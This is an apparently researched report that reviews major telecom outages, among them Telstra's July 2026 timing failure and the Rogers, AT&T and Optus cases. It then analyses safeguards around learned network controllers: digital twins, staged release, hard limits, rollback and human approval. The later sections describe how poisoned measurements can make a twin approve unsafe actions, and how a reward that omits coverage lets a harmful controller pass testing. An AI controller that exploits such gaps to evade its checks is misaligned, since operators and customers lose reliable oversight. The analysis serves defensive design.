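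Technology Audit Partners' *Findings Report on the July 8th Telstra Outage* (2026), the external investigation that Telstra commissioned, describes a sound original design for distributing time. From 2010, three clocks at Australia's National Measurement Institute sent the time to two stratum 2 servers in Sydney and Melbourne. These passed it to three stratum 3 servers in Sydney, Melbourne and Perth, which passed it to the mobile core.

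In 2020 Telstra weakened this design when it replaced ageing equipment. The stratum 3 server in Melbourne was left with Sydney as its only time source. Telstra also let the servers take time from any machine that seemed accurate, including machines they were supposed to serve. This allowed timing loops, in which a server takes its time from a machine that got its own time from that server. Sources in a loop look independent, but their agreement is not evidence that the time is right.

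By October 2025 the Melbourne server was losing its connection to Sydney several times a day. Its stratum had risen to 5, which meant it was taking its time from a stratum 4 machine further down the chain, so a loop already existed. The staff working on the fault did not recognise this. They connected the server to a GPS card inside the equipment, which stopped the alarms but also made Melbourne a stratum 1 source, equal in rank to the national institute's clocks. Nobody opened a ticket to find out why the connection kept failing.

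The GPS card lacked a software update that prevents a known date error. The supplier had announced the update, but Telstra judged it unnecessary because the card was only a spare, and did not revisit that decision when the card became the server's main source. TelSoc's *CommsDay Story of the Week* (2026), which covers Telstra's evidence to a Senate inquiry, mentions a notice from 2022 and a reminder in January 2026, about three months after the card had come into use.

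### The night of 8 July

At 2:50 a.m. technicians in Melbourne switched the timing equipment back on after replacing its chassis to fix a power supply, and the GPS card restarted with the wrong date. GPS satellites broadcast the current week as a number from 0 to 1,023, which restarts from 0 after almost 20 years, most recently in April 2019. The receiver has to determine which cycle it is in. This card had not received the update it needed, so it assumed the previous cycle and reported a date 1,024 weeks in the past, 22 November 2006.

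The wrong date then spread from server to server. Suppose a core computer compares three time sources. If one reports 2006 and the other two report 2026, the computer ignores the wrong date. But if the other two take their time from Melbourne, directly or through other machines, all three soon report 2006. In Telstra's network, the core systems accepted the date once most of their available sources reported it. Melbourne's high rank made other servers more likely to choose it as a source, and the chassis replacement had also switched off the stratum 2 server there.

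Calls and data sessions began to fail at 3:38 a.m. Network equipment proves its identity with digital certificates that have start and end dates. A certificate issued in 2024 is not yet valid in 2006, so certificates stopped working and phones failed to register. At about 4 a.m. the mobility management entities (MMEs), which register phones in 4G as the AMF does in 5G, began to reset. The phones they had served lost their connection, and the remaining MMEs could neither reconnect them all nor carry the normal traffic.

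Staff noticed a flood of timing alarms at 4:20 a.m., but Telstra did not isolate the Melbourne server until 7:11, more than four hours after the restart. The alarms from the timing equipment itself did not appear in the standard monitoring tools, and a few people checked them during business hours. Support staff could not find a record of that night's change or the right people to call. The two timing engineers who had worked on it were by then on mandatory rest.

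At its peak, the outage affected about 45 per cent of calls and data sessions. Most customers on monthly contracts had service again by 12:12 p.m., but correcting the clocks did not repair everything. A signalling controller had already written the wrong date into the records of about 30,000 blocks of internet addresses, and the network refused phones that used those addresses, even when it had free capacity. Telstra and its supplier first worked around the bad records and later removed them. The last faults ended on 11 July. Restoring the old setting would not have been enough, which matters for the design of rollbacks, which the next section covers.

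During the outage, 58,835 emergency calls got through and 604 failed. Of the 604 callers, 172 later connected over a competitor's network. Telstra checked on all of them, and asked the police to look for the 144 it could not reach. Nobody reported any serious harm.

### Why the remaining nodes could not cope

Technology Audit Partners does not give the number of MMEs or their load, so this example uses invented figures. Ten nodes share the work of registering phones, and each runs at 65 per cent of its capacity. If $k$ of the $n$ nodes fail and the rest take over their work, the load on each remaining node is

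$$u = \frac{nL}{n-k}$$

where $L$ is the load before the failure. The ten nodes carry 6.5 units of work in total. With three nodes gone, the other seven run at 93 per cent. With four gone, the other six would have to run at 108 per cent, which they can't do. If one of the overloaded nodes then fails too, the load on the other five rises to 130 per cent. An operator could lose three nodes without customers noticing, and wrongly conclude that the network had plenty of room to spare.

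These figures leave out reconnection. A phone that has lost its node has to register again, which takes far more signalling than staying connected. Suppose one registration creates as much work as a phone normally does in an hour. The phones on the four failed nodes normally create 2.6 units of load. If they all try to register within ten minutes, they add 15.6 units, more than ten healthy nodes can carry. Phones that fail to register try again, so the load doesn't fall by itself.

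Repairing the four nodes is therefore only part of the recovery. If the operator lets the phones back evenly over $T$ hours, registration adds $2.6/T$ units to a normal load that climbs back to 6.5. The ten nodes can handle this if

$$\frac{2.6}{T} + 6.5 \le 10$$

which gives a $T$ of at least 45 minutes. If every phone in the country had lost its connection, the first term would be $6.5/T$, and the operator would need almost two hours.

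### No test of the time served

Telstra had given the chassis replacement level 5, its highest risk rating, but nobody checked beforehand which equipment and software were in place. The technical review of the written procedure was inadequate, and the change was approved locally. After the restart, nobody tested whether the server was giving out the correct time, its only important function. Telstra told the Senate inquiry that the technicians had followed the documented procedure. Technology Audit Partners considers that procedure insufficient for a change of this kind.

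The checks were missing because Telstra had no central record of how its timing servers were configured, so there was nothing to compare the Melbourne server with. The investigators recommend that Telstra treat timing, along with routing and address lookup, as one of the few functions on which the whole network depends. Spare equipment in other cities is not enough to protect these functions. Telstra had timing servers in three cities, and the wrong date reached core systems that depended on all of them.

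In *What we've learned from the external investigation of our July outage*, Telstra accepts the findings. It has moved its services to newer timing servers, added alarms and introduced more laboratory testing of changes.

### Rogers and AT&T: failure within minutes

The Rogers outage of 8 July 2022 began during the sixth of seven phases of an upgrade, when staff deleted a filter from some routers to tidy their configuration. The filter had limited how much routing information these routers passed on. According to Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), an independent report for the Canadian regulator, the core routers then received more routes than they could process and began failing within two minutes. A limit on the number of routes they accepted would have prevented this, but Rogers had not set one.

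The Rogers outage lasted about 26 hours and cut off more than 12 million customers. Engineers managed the network over the same core that had failed, so they couldn't reach the routers remotely, and many couldn't phone each other either. They needed about 14 hours to find the cause, partly because Rogers had made several changes that night and they suspected the wrong one first. During the recovery, Rogers slowed registration to avoid an overload, a lesson from an outage in April 2021.

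AT&T, by contrast, diagnosed its outage quickly but recovered slowly. According to the *February 22, 2024 AT&T Mobility Network Outage Report and Findings* (2024) from the FCC, the US communications regulator, an employee added a wrongly configured piece of equipment to the network at 2:42 a.m. AT&T's procedures required a colleague to review the configuration first, but nobody did. Other equipment passed the error on, and an automatic protection mode disconnected every device to stop the error from spreading. AT&T customers across the country lost service three minutes after the change.

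AT&T removed the faulty equipment in nearly two hours, but reconnecting devices took up most of the outage. More than 125 million devices were registered on the network, and the registration systems could not handle the requests when devices tried to reconnect. Engineers blocked access to congested systems and restarted some of them, but registrations did not return to normal until 12:30 p.m.

Emergency calls failed in both the Rogers and AT&T outages partly because the radio networks stayed on. Many Rogers phones therefore did not switch to a competitor's network. An AT&T phone that showed "SOS" could call 911 over another operator's cell but not over AT&T's.

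### Optus: ordinary calls worked

The Optus outage of 18 September 2025 affected fewer people but was linked to deaths. Nokia, Optus's contractor, was upgrading 18 firewalls one at a time, and the first 15 upgrades had gone well. Optus's board later commissioned a review from Kerry Schott, a business executive, and TelSoc's *CommsDay Story of the Week* covered the findings in December 2025.

For the sixteenth firewall, an Optus engineer decided to isolate the equipment as a precaution, although none of the six earlier upgrades of this type had needed it. Isolation is safe only if the operator reroutes the traffic first. The instructions to Nokia did not make this clear, and Nokia picked a procedure from 2022 that lacked this step. Three reviewers missed the omission. Nokia also rated the change as having no impact, so it skipped a deeper engineering review.

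When Nokia locked the gateway shortly after midnight, ordinary calls failed briefly and then moved to other gateways, but most emergency calls did not move. A phone has to register again for each emergency call, and if the usual gateway does not respond, it must choose between another gateway, another operator and another radio technology. Optus had shortened the timer that governs these attempts from 600 seconds to 10 because one model of phone could not retry after a failed emergency call. Other Australian operators use 150 to 600 seconds. The short timer appears to have made phones less likely to switch to another operator, and Optus has since set it back to 600 seconds.

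During the Optus outage, 150 of 605 emergency calls connected, 66 of them over a competitor's network. Manekar and Lahiri (2025) report in *Inquiry into deadly Optus emergency call outage found failures in firewall upgrade* that two of the failed calls resulted in deaths. The Australian communications regulator, ACMA (2026), has since taken Optus to court.

The outage lasted almost 14 hours because staff repeatedly dismissed or missed the warning signs. Two alerts went off soon after the work began, and Nokia's staff attributed the first to the planned change. Optus asked whether the second was related to the firewall work but did not investigate further. Checks after the work showed more calls failing, but the engineers overlooked this. Optus monitored emergency calls as a national total, in which about 32 failures an hour in a few states did not stand out. Five customers reported the problem,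 but the call centre did not pass on their reports. Optus tested emergency calls only after an ambulance service contacted it at 1:31 p.m.

### Verizon: little established officially

Verizon's outage of 14 January 2026 lasted at least ten hours and affected millions of customers, according to the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Seeks Information* (2026), a notice published two weeks later. In the notice, the FCC gives no cause and asks the public whether emergency calls failed. Broadband Breakfast's *Verizon Says Major Outage Caused by ‘Software Issue’* (2026) reports that Verizon blamed a "software issue" and saw no sign of a cyberattack. A "software issue" could be a faulty update, a wrong configuration or an error by a learned controller.

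| Outage | Trigger | How it spread | Duration | Emergency calls lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rogers, July 2022 | Staff deleted a routing filter | Too many routes crashed the core routers | About 26 hours | Figures withheld |
| AT&T, February 2024 | Wrongly configured equipment | Automatic protection disconnected all devices, then registrations overloaded the network | At least 12 hours | More than 25,000 |
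| Optus, September 2025 | Gateway locked without diverting traffic | Ordinary calls moved to other gateways, most emergency calls did not | Almost 14 hours | 455 of 605 |
| Verizon, January 2026 | "Software issue" | Not established | At least 10 hours | Not established |
| Telstra, July 2026 | Timing server restarted with a 2006 date | Servers agreed on the wrong date, MMEs reset, the rest were overloaded | About 9 hours for most, 3 days for the last faults | 604, of which 172 callers later connected |

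### Were these outages caused by automation?

People made the change that started each of the four explained outages, but ordinary automation contributed to three of them. Telstra's core systems compared time sources by a fixed procedure, and AT&T's protection mode disconnected the phones. At Rogers, an algorithm's risk rating determined how carefully staff should check each change. The algorithm first rated the seven-phase upgrade as high risk, but it lowered the rating because earlier phases had succeeded. By the sixth phase the rating was low, so staff did not need higher approval or a laboratory test.

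This does not show that learned controllers are safer than people, because operators still make most changes to the core by hand, and so most outages that start with such a change will start with a person. A fair comparison would need the rate of serious failures when people and software make the same type of change, and the investigations do not include those figures.

### How automation could make an outage worse

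Software can repeat an error much faster than people can notice it. Suppose an engineer has to change the handover offset on 5,000 cells, uses the wrong sign, and takes two minutes per cell. The job would take more than four working weeks, and complaints about the first cells would probably stop it on the first day. An agent that makes 50 changes a second would make the same error on all 5,000 cells in 100 seconds. If the network reports its performance every 15 minutes, the first report will probably arrive after the last wrong change.

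The failure at Optus was limited to three states and territories and part of a fourth because Nokia worked on one firewall at a time. Software that followed the same faulty procedure on all the firewalls in one night could have cut off emergency calls in the rest of the country as well. Software can also work in stages, but the operator has to require this, and speed is one of the reasons operators buy the software.

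Controllers can also fail together because they rely on the same false data. Telstra's sources agreed because they had copied one another. An energy-saving app, a load-balancing app and a diagnostic agent that all read the shared data layer would likewise agree on a false load figure, even if three different vendors had built them. Using one trained model for every cell in the country has a similar effect, since a situation the model handles badly will produce the same mistake wherever it occurs.

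An outage also creates conditions that rarely appear in a controller's training data. When phones can't register, cells carry little traffic, as they do on a quiet night, so an energy-saving controller might switch off capacity cells just before millions of phones reconnect. A load-balancing controller might send the phones of a failing cell to a neighbour that is already close to its limit. Such behaviour does not appear in any of the investigation reports, but few operators were using machine-learning controllers with this much freedom when the outages happened. Conflicts between apps, which an earlier section covers, would be harder to resolve while other parts of the network are failing.

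The Rogers algorithm illustrates the danger of giving software more freedom on the basis of past success. Five successful phases showed that the staff could carry out those phases, but they were little evidence about deleting a filter, which was a different and more dangerous step. The reputation scores that the NGMN Alliance proposes for agents could fail in the same way. An agent might earn a high score from thousands of harmless offset changes and then be allowed to change a core router because of that score. A separate score for each type of change would avoid this, but rare and dangerous changes would have too few past cases to justify a high score.

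The AT&T protection mode is harder to judge. It cut off every customer, and the FCC lists the lack of controls to limit the outage among the failures. But it stopped a bad configuration from spreading further, as its designers intended, and the FCC does not estimate what would have happened without it.

### Checks that software could have run

The strongest case for automation is that people skipped simple checks in all four outages. In *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Encourages Communications Service Providers* (2024), a follow-up notice on the AT&T outage, the FCC concluded that known good practice could probably have prevented or reduced it. The practices include testing before and after a change and having a plan to undo it, and all of them were almost a decade old or older. Software can block a change until it passes a test, even late at night when staff are tired.

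| Outage | Check that nobody made, or made properly | What software would need to make it |
|---|---|---|
| Telstra | Compare the restarted server's date with other clocks | Clocks that do not take their time from that server |
| Optus | Make test emergency calls after locking the gateway | Test phones in each affected state |
| AT&T | Compare the new equipment with the approved design | An approved design in a form software can read |
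| Rogers | Try out the deletion of the filter in a laboratory | A laboratory that resembles the live network |

Telstra's server was built in 2011, so a simple rule rejecting any earlier date would have caught the error. This check does not need a learned model, and a fixed rule is easier to verify.

Software would also have found some of these problems sooner. At Optus, it could have tracked failed emergency calls by state. At Rogers, it could have searched the night's changes for one made just before the routers failed, but only over a connection that did not depend on the failed core.

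How much this would have helped depends on what the operator automates. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025), a blog post on the Schott review, disputes the review's conclusion that staff were careless and did not follow procedure. The engineer who locked the gateway followed the chosen procedure exactly, and three colleagues had approved it. The post argues that the review should have asked why each decision made sense to the people involved. If the post is right, software that only carried out the procedure would have caused the same outage. To prevent it, a program would have had to check something outside the procedure, such as whether emergency calls still connected or why the procedure differed from the one Nokia had used at the same exchange weeks earlier.

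Xona Partners recommends that operators use software to suppress the unnecessary alarms that a planned change sets off, so that staff can focus on important ones. At Optus, staff dismissed an important alarm because they assumed it was one of the unnecessary ones. A filter trained on past maintenance could easily have hidden it, because most alarms during maintenance are harmless. A safer filter would never hide alarms about emergency calls, and would show any other alarm that continued after the work should have ended.

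Xona Partners supports automation overall but advises Rogers to audit its tools continuously, so that errors in the tools or poor data do not cause another outage. Poor data can be hard to detect. Telstra's records did not show that the GPS card was in use, so a program using them to assess the chassis replacement would have treated the card as an unused spare, as Telstra's staff did. Checking the time the server was sending out would have exposed the error.

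These cases are a good reason to automate tests before automating changes to the core. A faulty test usually delays a good change and may tempt staff to skip it, whereas a faulty change to a timing server or core router can cut off millions of people. The argument is weaker for single cells, where a mistake affects few customers and software can reverse it quickly. Operators already let software put cells to sleep and wake them again.

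## Testing, limits and rollback around a learned controller

Operators can place several safeguards between a learned controller's decision and the live network. Suppose an operator wants to let a controller set the handover offsets of 5,000 cells. The table lists the safeguards in their usual order, with what each could do about the failures described so far. These entries are inferred from how each safeguard works, not measured.

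| Layer | False inputs | Flawed objective | Conflict between apps | Cascading change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline test | Only if the test data contain them | Yes, if it measures more than the reward | No, if the app runs alone | No |
| Digital twin | No, if it reads the same false data | Yes, for effects it models | Yes, if the other apps run in it too | Only if it models the core |
| Shadow running | Sometimes, if the proposals look odd | Sometimes, if the proposals look odd | No | No |
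| Release to a few cells | Only if they occur during the trial | Often | Yes, in those cells | Rarely, but fewer cells suffer |
| Hard limits | Reduce the damage | Only for goals written as limits | Reduce the damage | Slow it down |
| Monitoring | With an independent source | If it measures what the reward omits | Shows the harm, not the cause | Yes, perhaps too late |
| Automatic rollback | Undoes the setting | Undoes the setting | May restart the conflict | Often incomplete |
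| Human approval | Rarely | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes |

### Offline tests and digital twins

An offline test replays logs and records what the controller would have done. It puts no customer at risk, but like training on logs, it can't reveal the effects of settings that engineers never tried. If they always kept the offsets between −2 and 2 dB, the logs don't show what happens at 6 dB.

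A digital twin is a simulated copy of a particular network, kept up to date with measurements, that can estimate the effect of untried settings. *Tutorial on Closed-Loop and Application-Aware Digital Twins for Future Wireless Networks* (2026) describes standardised uses of twins, including checking an energy-saving policy before it goes live and simulating floods of control messages, natural disasters and risky configuration changes. A twin can predict a failure only if it models the part that fails. For example, a twin of the Rogers core would have predicted the 2022 outage only if it included the number of routes each router could hold.

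Small twins can be accurate. In *A Network Digital Twin of a 5G Private Network*, Costa, Zhou and Granelli (2025) found that their twin of a laboratory network closely reproduced its behaviour. *Colosseum* (2024) describes xApps that engineers trained on the Colosseum emulator and moved to real indoor and outdoor radio platforms, where they showed comparable trends. Lu and colleagues cite a twin that matched live indicators with up to 96 per cent accuracy, though only on one experimental platform.

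### How a twin differs from the network

*MIRAGE* (2026) compared a twin with a real indoor 5G cell serving two phones, each on its own slice. Software had to bring the slices' download speeds under caps of 25 and 10 Mbit/s. It tried smaller and smaller shares of resource blocks in the twin until one met the cap, then applied that share to the real cell. For the phone with a clear line of sight to the antenna, the twin's speed before any change was within 1.45 per cent of the real one, and one change to the live cell was enough. For the other phone, which had a conference room between it and the antenna, the twin's speed was 36.5 per cent too low, and the software changed the live cell four times, to shares of 65, 35, 25 and finally 20 per cent.

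The figure of 1.45 per cent makes the twin look more accurate than it is. The test sent 50 Mbit/s to each phone, and the phone in plain view received nearly all of it in both the twin and the real network, so the match gives little information about how much either link could carry. Once the cap applied, the twin's speed differed from the real one. The error on the other phone could also have hidden a breach of the cap. If the twin always read 36.5 per cent low, it would show 10 Mbit/s when the real speed was almost 16. Only the twin's readings could start a new search, so the software would have treated the cap as met.

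In *Constraint-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Resource Orchestration in Mobile Networks*, Liu, Choi and Han (2021) trained a controller in a simulator to divide radio, transport and computing capacity among slices, then ran it unchanged on a 4G testbed. About 90 per cent of the application's delays were below 0.73 seconds in the simulator, but only 62 per cent were on the testbed. The range widened from 0.70–0.76 seconds to 0.69–0.83, mostly at the slow end, which matters because service guarantees usually concern the slow cases.

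Some of the causes are effects that simulators tend to leave out, such as retransmissions, signalling traffic and processing delays (Ebrahimi Dorcheh, Seyfi and colleagues, 2026, *MORPH*). The researchers trained a controller on an equal mix of simulated throughput and throughput measured on a full 5G software stack. It was more robust across their scenarios than controllers trained on either source alone, though not better on every measure. The final tests activated one phone at a time, so they did not show how the controller copes with phones competing for capacity.

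Twins are probably least accurate when traffic competes for capacity. *Atlas* (2022) found that the gap between a simulator and a real system grew with user traffic, in both the average and the spread. A twin checked only under light traffic may therefore be wrong under heavy traffic. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends comparing extremes as well as averages, including bursts of lost packets and the delay that only the slowest 5 per cent of packets exceed. *A Lightweight, Open-Source Network Digital Twin Blueprint for IoT-Edge Environments* (2026) adds that engineers should fix the tolerance for each measure, and the rules for discarding failed runs, before they collect any data. Otherwise they may be tempted to loosen the tolerance to fit the results.

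Accurate prediction doesn't guarantee a good controller either. Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *Toward Trustworthy Digital Twins in AI Agent-based Wireless Network Optimization*, built 100 twins from 36 hours of data from one real base station. They trained a controller in each twin and ran all 100 controllers on the real cell. Several twins that predicted traffic well produced poor controllers. A better way to choose twins was to score how far the long-run reward could differ if a controller took the same actions in the twin and in the network. Training in only the five twins with the best scores gave a result comparable to the best of all 100. However, the score only compares rewards, so if the reward leaves out coverage, a controller that cuts people off can still pass testing in a twin with a perfect score.

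### Settling a conflict with a wrong twin

A twin can also choose between conflicting commands while the apps are running. Almohammedi, Balfaqih and colleagues (July 2026), in *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN*, simulated seven cells. For the middle cell, an energy-saving app requested a transmit power of 10 dBm and a coverage app requested 46. The software could pick either value or one of 19 steps between them. The twin predicted a score for each:

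$$U = T - w P$$

Here $T$ is the total throughput in Mbit/s, $P$ the transmit power in watts and $w$ the weight the operator puts on saving a watt. The researchers then made the twin overestimate the neighbouring cells' transmit power by up to 10 dB.

Their safeguard compares the predicted score $\hat U$ with the observed one after every step and keeps a running average of the error:

$$\varepsilon_t = 0.7\,\varepsilon_{t-1} + 0.3\,\big|\hat U_t - U_t\big|$$

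While $\varepsilon$ is below 1, the software follows the twin. Otherwise it uses the setting with the best score so far in the live network. If the twin's error jumps to 10 and stays there, $\varepsilon$ reaches 3 after one step and the software stops following the twin. With a constant error of 1.2 the switch takes six steps, and with a constant error of 0.9 it never happens.

With a twin error of 10 dB and $w = 0.1$, software that always trusted the twin scored on average 11.19 below the best possible result. With the safeguard, it scored 0.55 below. Throughput was about 64 Mbit/s with the safeguard and 53 Mbit/s without it.

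Several features of the test favour the safeguard. The same simulator played both the network and the twin, so the twin was wrong about only one number. During the first ten steps the twin was exactly right, which gave the software a near-perfect setting to fall back on. The best setting never changed afterwards, whereas in a live network the best setting from 3 a.m. could be bad at 8:30. The researchers also picked the threshold of 1 because it gave the lowest loss on the same runs they report. When they set $w$ to 1, the safeguard made little difference at large errors, because the twin's mistake pushed the power down towards a value that was nearly right anyway.

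The safeguard also measures the twin's error only at the setting in use. If the twin is accurate at the fallback setting but wrong elsewhere, the software could start relying on it again and get the same bad recommendation.

### Twins fed with false data

A digital twin reproduces any errors in its measurements. *Security and Privacy in O-RAN for 6G* (2026) warns that poisoned or replayed data can make a twin diverge from the network and approve unsafe control decisions. If a malicious app raises the load figures in the shared data layer, a twin that uses those figures will confirm the decisions the controller based on them.

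The best figures on this come from industrial plants. In *BALLAST* (2026), attackers poisoned 10 per cent of the data used to build a learned digital twin of a plant, and the twin approved an unsafe action in 78.5 per cent of trials. Adding a mass-balance check reduced this to 12.1 per cent. Mass balance is the rule that what flows into the plant must either flow out or stay inside. If the twin and the sensors agree but the balance is off, someone has probably altered the sensor data. If the twin and the sensors disagree but the balance holds, the twin is wrong. An attacker who knows the balance equation can get past the check by making the false figures satisfy it.

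Operators can check a mobile network's measurements against data from a separate source. The traffic that cells report should roughly match the traffic through the core gateway, and a cell reported as off should draw little electricity. The separate source matters because two safeguards that each miss 10 per cent of bad changes together miss 1 per cent if they fail independently, but up to 10 per cent if they rely on the same false data.

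### Shadow running and release to a few cells

In shadow running, the new controller receives live data and makes proposals while the old controller stays in charge. Lu and colleagues explain that engineers can check the proposals for late answers, unsupported commands, broken limits and disagreements with the old controller. However, shadow running doesn't show what a proposal would have done. If the new controller proposes an offset of 4 dB and the old one keeps it at 0 dB, engineers can't tell from the log whether phones would have switched back and forth between the cells. They therefore can't see the conflicts and cascades the new controller would cause until it acts.

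The next step is to let the learned controller act in a few cells and compare them with similar cells that keep the old controller. Suppose 0.5 per cent of calls normally drop and the new controller doubles this to 1 per cent. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the increase, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, the operator needs about 3,700 calls in each group. Twenty cells per group, with 200 calls a day each, would handle that many in a day. If the rate rises only to 0.6 per cent, the operator needs about 68,000 calls in each group, which would take the same cells 17 days. Calls in the same cell tend to fail together, so the number of calls needed in practice is higher.

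The trial can also worsen service for customers. *ColO-RAN* (2021) reports that further training on a live network adapted a controller to local conditions but temporarily lowered performance while the controller explored.

Some failures appear only at scale. If a bad offset in 20 cells drops a few hundred phones, the core registers them again without difficulty. The same offset in 5,000 cells could overload the registration systems, which the 20-cell trial would not have revealed. Other changes, such as a change to a clock that serves the whole country, cannot be tried at small scale. A trial in 20 suburban cells is also weak evidence of how a change will affect coverage on a road bridge or in a village with one mast.

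### Hard limits

A hard limit is a written rule outside the model that refuses or corrects a command. It applies even if constrained training has failed to teach the controller to avoid bad actions. The operator might allow offsets only between −3 and 3 dB, and forbid switching off any cell that provides someone's only coverage. In the arbiter experiment by Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, a simple limit of this kind accounted for almost all the rejections.

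Limits differ in how much they depend on measurements. The software can enforce the range for the offset without any measurements, by comparing the command with two fixed numbers. A rule that forbids switching off cells above 25 per cent load depends on a load figure, which an attacker may have changed. Where possible, operators should write limits that the software can check from the command alone.

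Limiting how fast an agent can change cells also helps, because it could otherwise change all 5,000 before the first performance report. If the operator allows changes to 100 cells per 15-minute reporting period, a wrong offset reaches only 100 cells in that time. Operators value a fast response to storms, which the limit would hinder because a good change would take 12.5 hours to reach every cell. The operator could raise the limit in an emergency, but errors would then also spread faster while the network is already weak.

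### Monitoring after a change

Monitoring software is often a learned model itself, and a change to the network can make it inaccurate. *RANPilot* (Yu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested an anomaly detector on a 5G testbed after planned additions of radio equipment. Its accuracy was 30 per cent in one layout and 50 per cent in another, where it kept mistaking ordinary interference between cells for illegal transmissions. Retraining on fresh data took about 20 minutes for the first layout and 24 for the second. An automatic rollback that relied on this detector could have undone a good upgrade.

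To avoid this, the researchers emulate the planned change, generate data from the emulation and retrain the detector in advance. Accuracy was then 89 and 97.5 per cent from the start. The method works only for planned changes and assumes that users and surroundings stay the same. The generated data were also noticeably less realistic for a site with no earlier measurements.

Simple tests remain valid after a network upgrade. For example, a test phone that places a call every few minutes checks the same thing however the cells are laid out. The tests should also cover outcomes that the controller's reward omits, such as the number of phones with no service.

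### When rollback does not restore service

Automatic rollback returns a setting to its earlier value when an indicator gets worse. This works well for a single offset, but it can fail when a change has lasting effects, because rollback restores the configuration without undoing everything the network did while the configuration was wrong. Examples include the wrong dates in Telstra's address records and the rush of phones to re-register at AT&T.

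If a controller keeps learning while a bad setting is in force, restoring the old setting does not undo what it learned during that time. The operator also has to restore an earlier version of the model. For this purpose, Lu and colleagues describe storing the data, model, code and test environment as linked versions.

Rolling back one controller's change can cause problems if other controllers have already reacted to it. For example, a controller might move phones from cell A to cell B at 10:00, and an energy-saving app might then detect low traffic on A and switch off its capacity cell at 10:10. If the first change is rolled back at 10:15, the phones return to A, which can no longer carry them. The operator can avoid this by undoing the changes in reverse order, starting with the capacity cell, but needs one log that covers all the apps.

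Rollback also needs a path to the equipment, which the Rogers engineers lost when their core failed. In the safer design, the router applies the new configuration provisionally and returns to the old one by itself unless a confirmation arrives within, say, ten minutes. If the change cuts the management link, the confirmation can't arrive, so the router reverts. An operator can lose this protection by letting software send the confirmation automatically before anyone has tested the service.

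Lu and colleagues found no common O-RAN conventions for rollback interfaces or for deciding when a learned controller may move from one stage of testing to the next. Each operator therefore has to set its own thresholds.

### Thirty thousand harmless changes

How much testing would be enough? Suppose an operator wants to show that fewer than 1 in 10,000 changes cause harm. If the true rate of harm is $p$ and the changes are independent, the chance of seeing no harm in $n$ changes is $(1-p)^n$. For 95 per cent confidence, this chance must be at most 5 per cent:

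$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

With $p = 1/10{,}000$, the operator needs 29,956 changes with no harmful ones. If one is harmful, the total required rises to about 47,000. The target isn't especially strict, since a controller that meets it exactly and changes 5,000 cells twice a day would still make one harmful change a day on average.

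Deutsche Telekom's RAN Guardian made just over 100 corrective actions in its first month. Even if all were harmless, they would show only that the rate of harm is below about 3 per cent, and at that pace 30,000 actions would take about 25 years. T-Mobile's network made about 30,000 antenna changes in a single storm, but these were far from independent because the same software was responding to the same weather. An error that appears only in summer crowds could not have shown up. Someone also has to check whether each change did harm, and a monitor that misses half of the harmful changes doubles the number of actions needed to show the same limit on the rate of harm.

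Retraining a model restarts the count of harmless changes, because those changes are evidence about the old model. The new model may behave almost identically, and an engineer could reasonably give the old record some weight, but the calculation doesn't show how much. Having to restart the count conflicts with the need to keep models current. Yu and colleagues retrain a model for every planned change to the network, so each version starts with no record, and a controller that learns continuously never builds one. Running 30,000 trials in a digital twin is quick, but it measures the rate of harm in the twin, which may differ from the rate in the live network.

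The operator can keep its safety evidence valid when the model changes by basing the safety case on something that stays fixed. If a fixed rule limits every offset to between −3 and 3 dB and the network has handled that whole range safely, the evidence still holds when a new model chooses among the same values. This works for the effect of a single setting, but less well for combinations of settings because there are far too many to try.

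### Human approval

According to the NGMN Alliance, today's partly autonomous networks still involve people, at least for approvals. The Alliance says that before operators can use agents at commercial scale, they need, among other things, practical human controls and validation in a digital twin.

People can't approve most of what a learned controller does. An xApp acts within a second, so a person can only approve its limits in advance. For slower controllers, the problem is volume. If the controller in the example makes 10,000 changes a day and each takes one minute to review, the operator needs 21 reviewers working eight-hour shifts without a break. At a harm rate of 1 in 10,000, each reviewer would see a harmful change about once in 21 working days, after approving thousands of good ones. By then, few would probably still be reading carefully.

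There is little evidence on how well people review such changes under time pressure. The outage investigations describe failed reviews but give no figure for the share of bad changes that reviewers catch. The cases are still discouraging, because people could read these planned changes beforehand. Three reviewers at Optus didn't notice that a step was missing from the procedure. At AT&T the required review did not happen, and at Rogers a lowered risk rating removed the need for senior approval. Staff also did badly under time pressure. At Optus they attributed an important alarm to the planned work, and Telstra took almost three hours after the flood of timing alarms to isolate the faulty server.

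An approval is also only as reliable as the information the reviewer sees. If the software shows the twin's forecast next to the proposed change, and the twin has the same false data as the controller, the forecast will make a bad change look safe. The reviewer needs at least one figure that came from neither the twin nor the controller, such as the result of a test call.

Human approval therefore works better for a few large decisions than for a stream of small ones. Engineers can spend an hour deciding whether a controller may expand from 20 cells to 500, whether to widen its limits, or whether to change a core router at all. For the core router, it helps to ask which test will show that emergency calls still connect and how to restore the old configuration if the management link fails.

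## What equipment and app certification tests

An operator that buys a base station, a management system or an app can ask for evidence that someone other than the vendor has tested it. For a learned controller, that evidence would ideally show how the controller reacts to altered measurements, whether its objective leaves out something customers need, how it behaves alongside other apps, and what changes after retraining. Telecom has several relevant schemes and standards, all voluntary unless a law or a customer's contract requires them, but their published test cases cover almost none of this.

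| Scheme or standard | Who tests | What they test | Version covered | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NESAS, with 3GPP's security tests | Independent auditors and laboratories | The vendor's processes and the security of one product | One release | In use |
| O-RAN ALLIANCE certificates and badges | Test centres that the alliance approves | Whether products follow the interface specifications and work together | The versions in the test | In use |
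| EU 5G scheme | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Requested, not finished |
| ETSI's security baseline for AI | Developers and operators, preferably with independent testers | The security of an AI system throughout its life | Each major update, as a recommendation | European standard since December 2025 |
| 3GPP's model management, TS 28.105 | The vendor's or operator's own software | A model's performance on test data | Each trained version | Part of the 5G specifications |

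### An audit of the vendor and a test of the product

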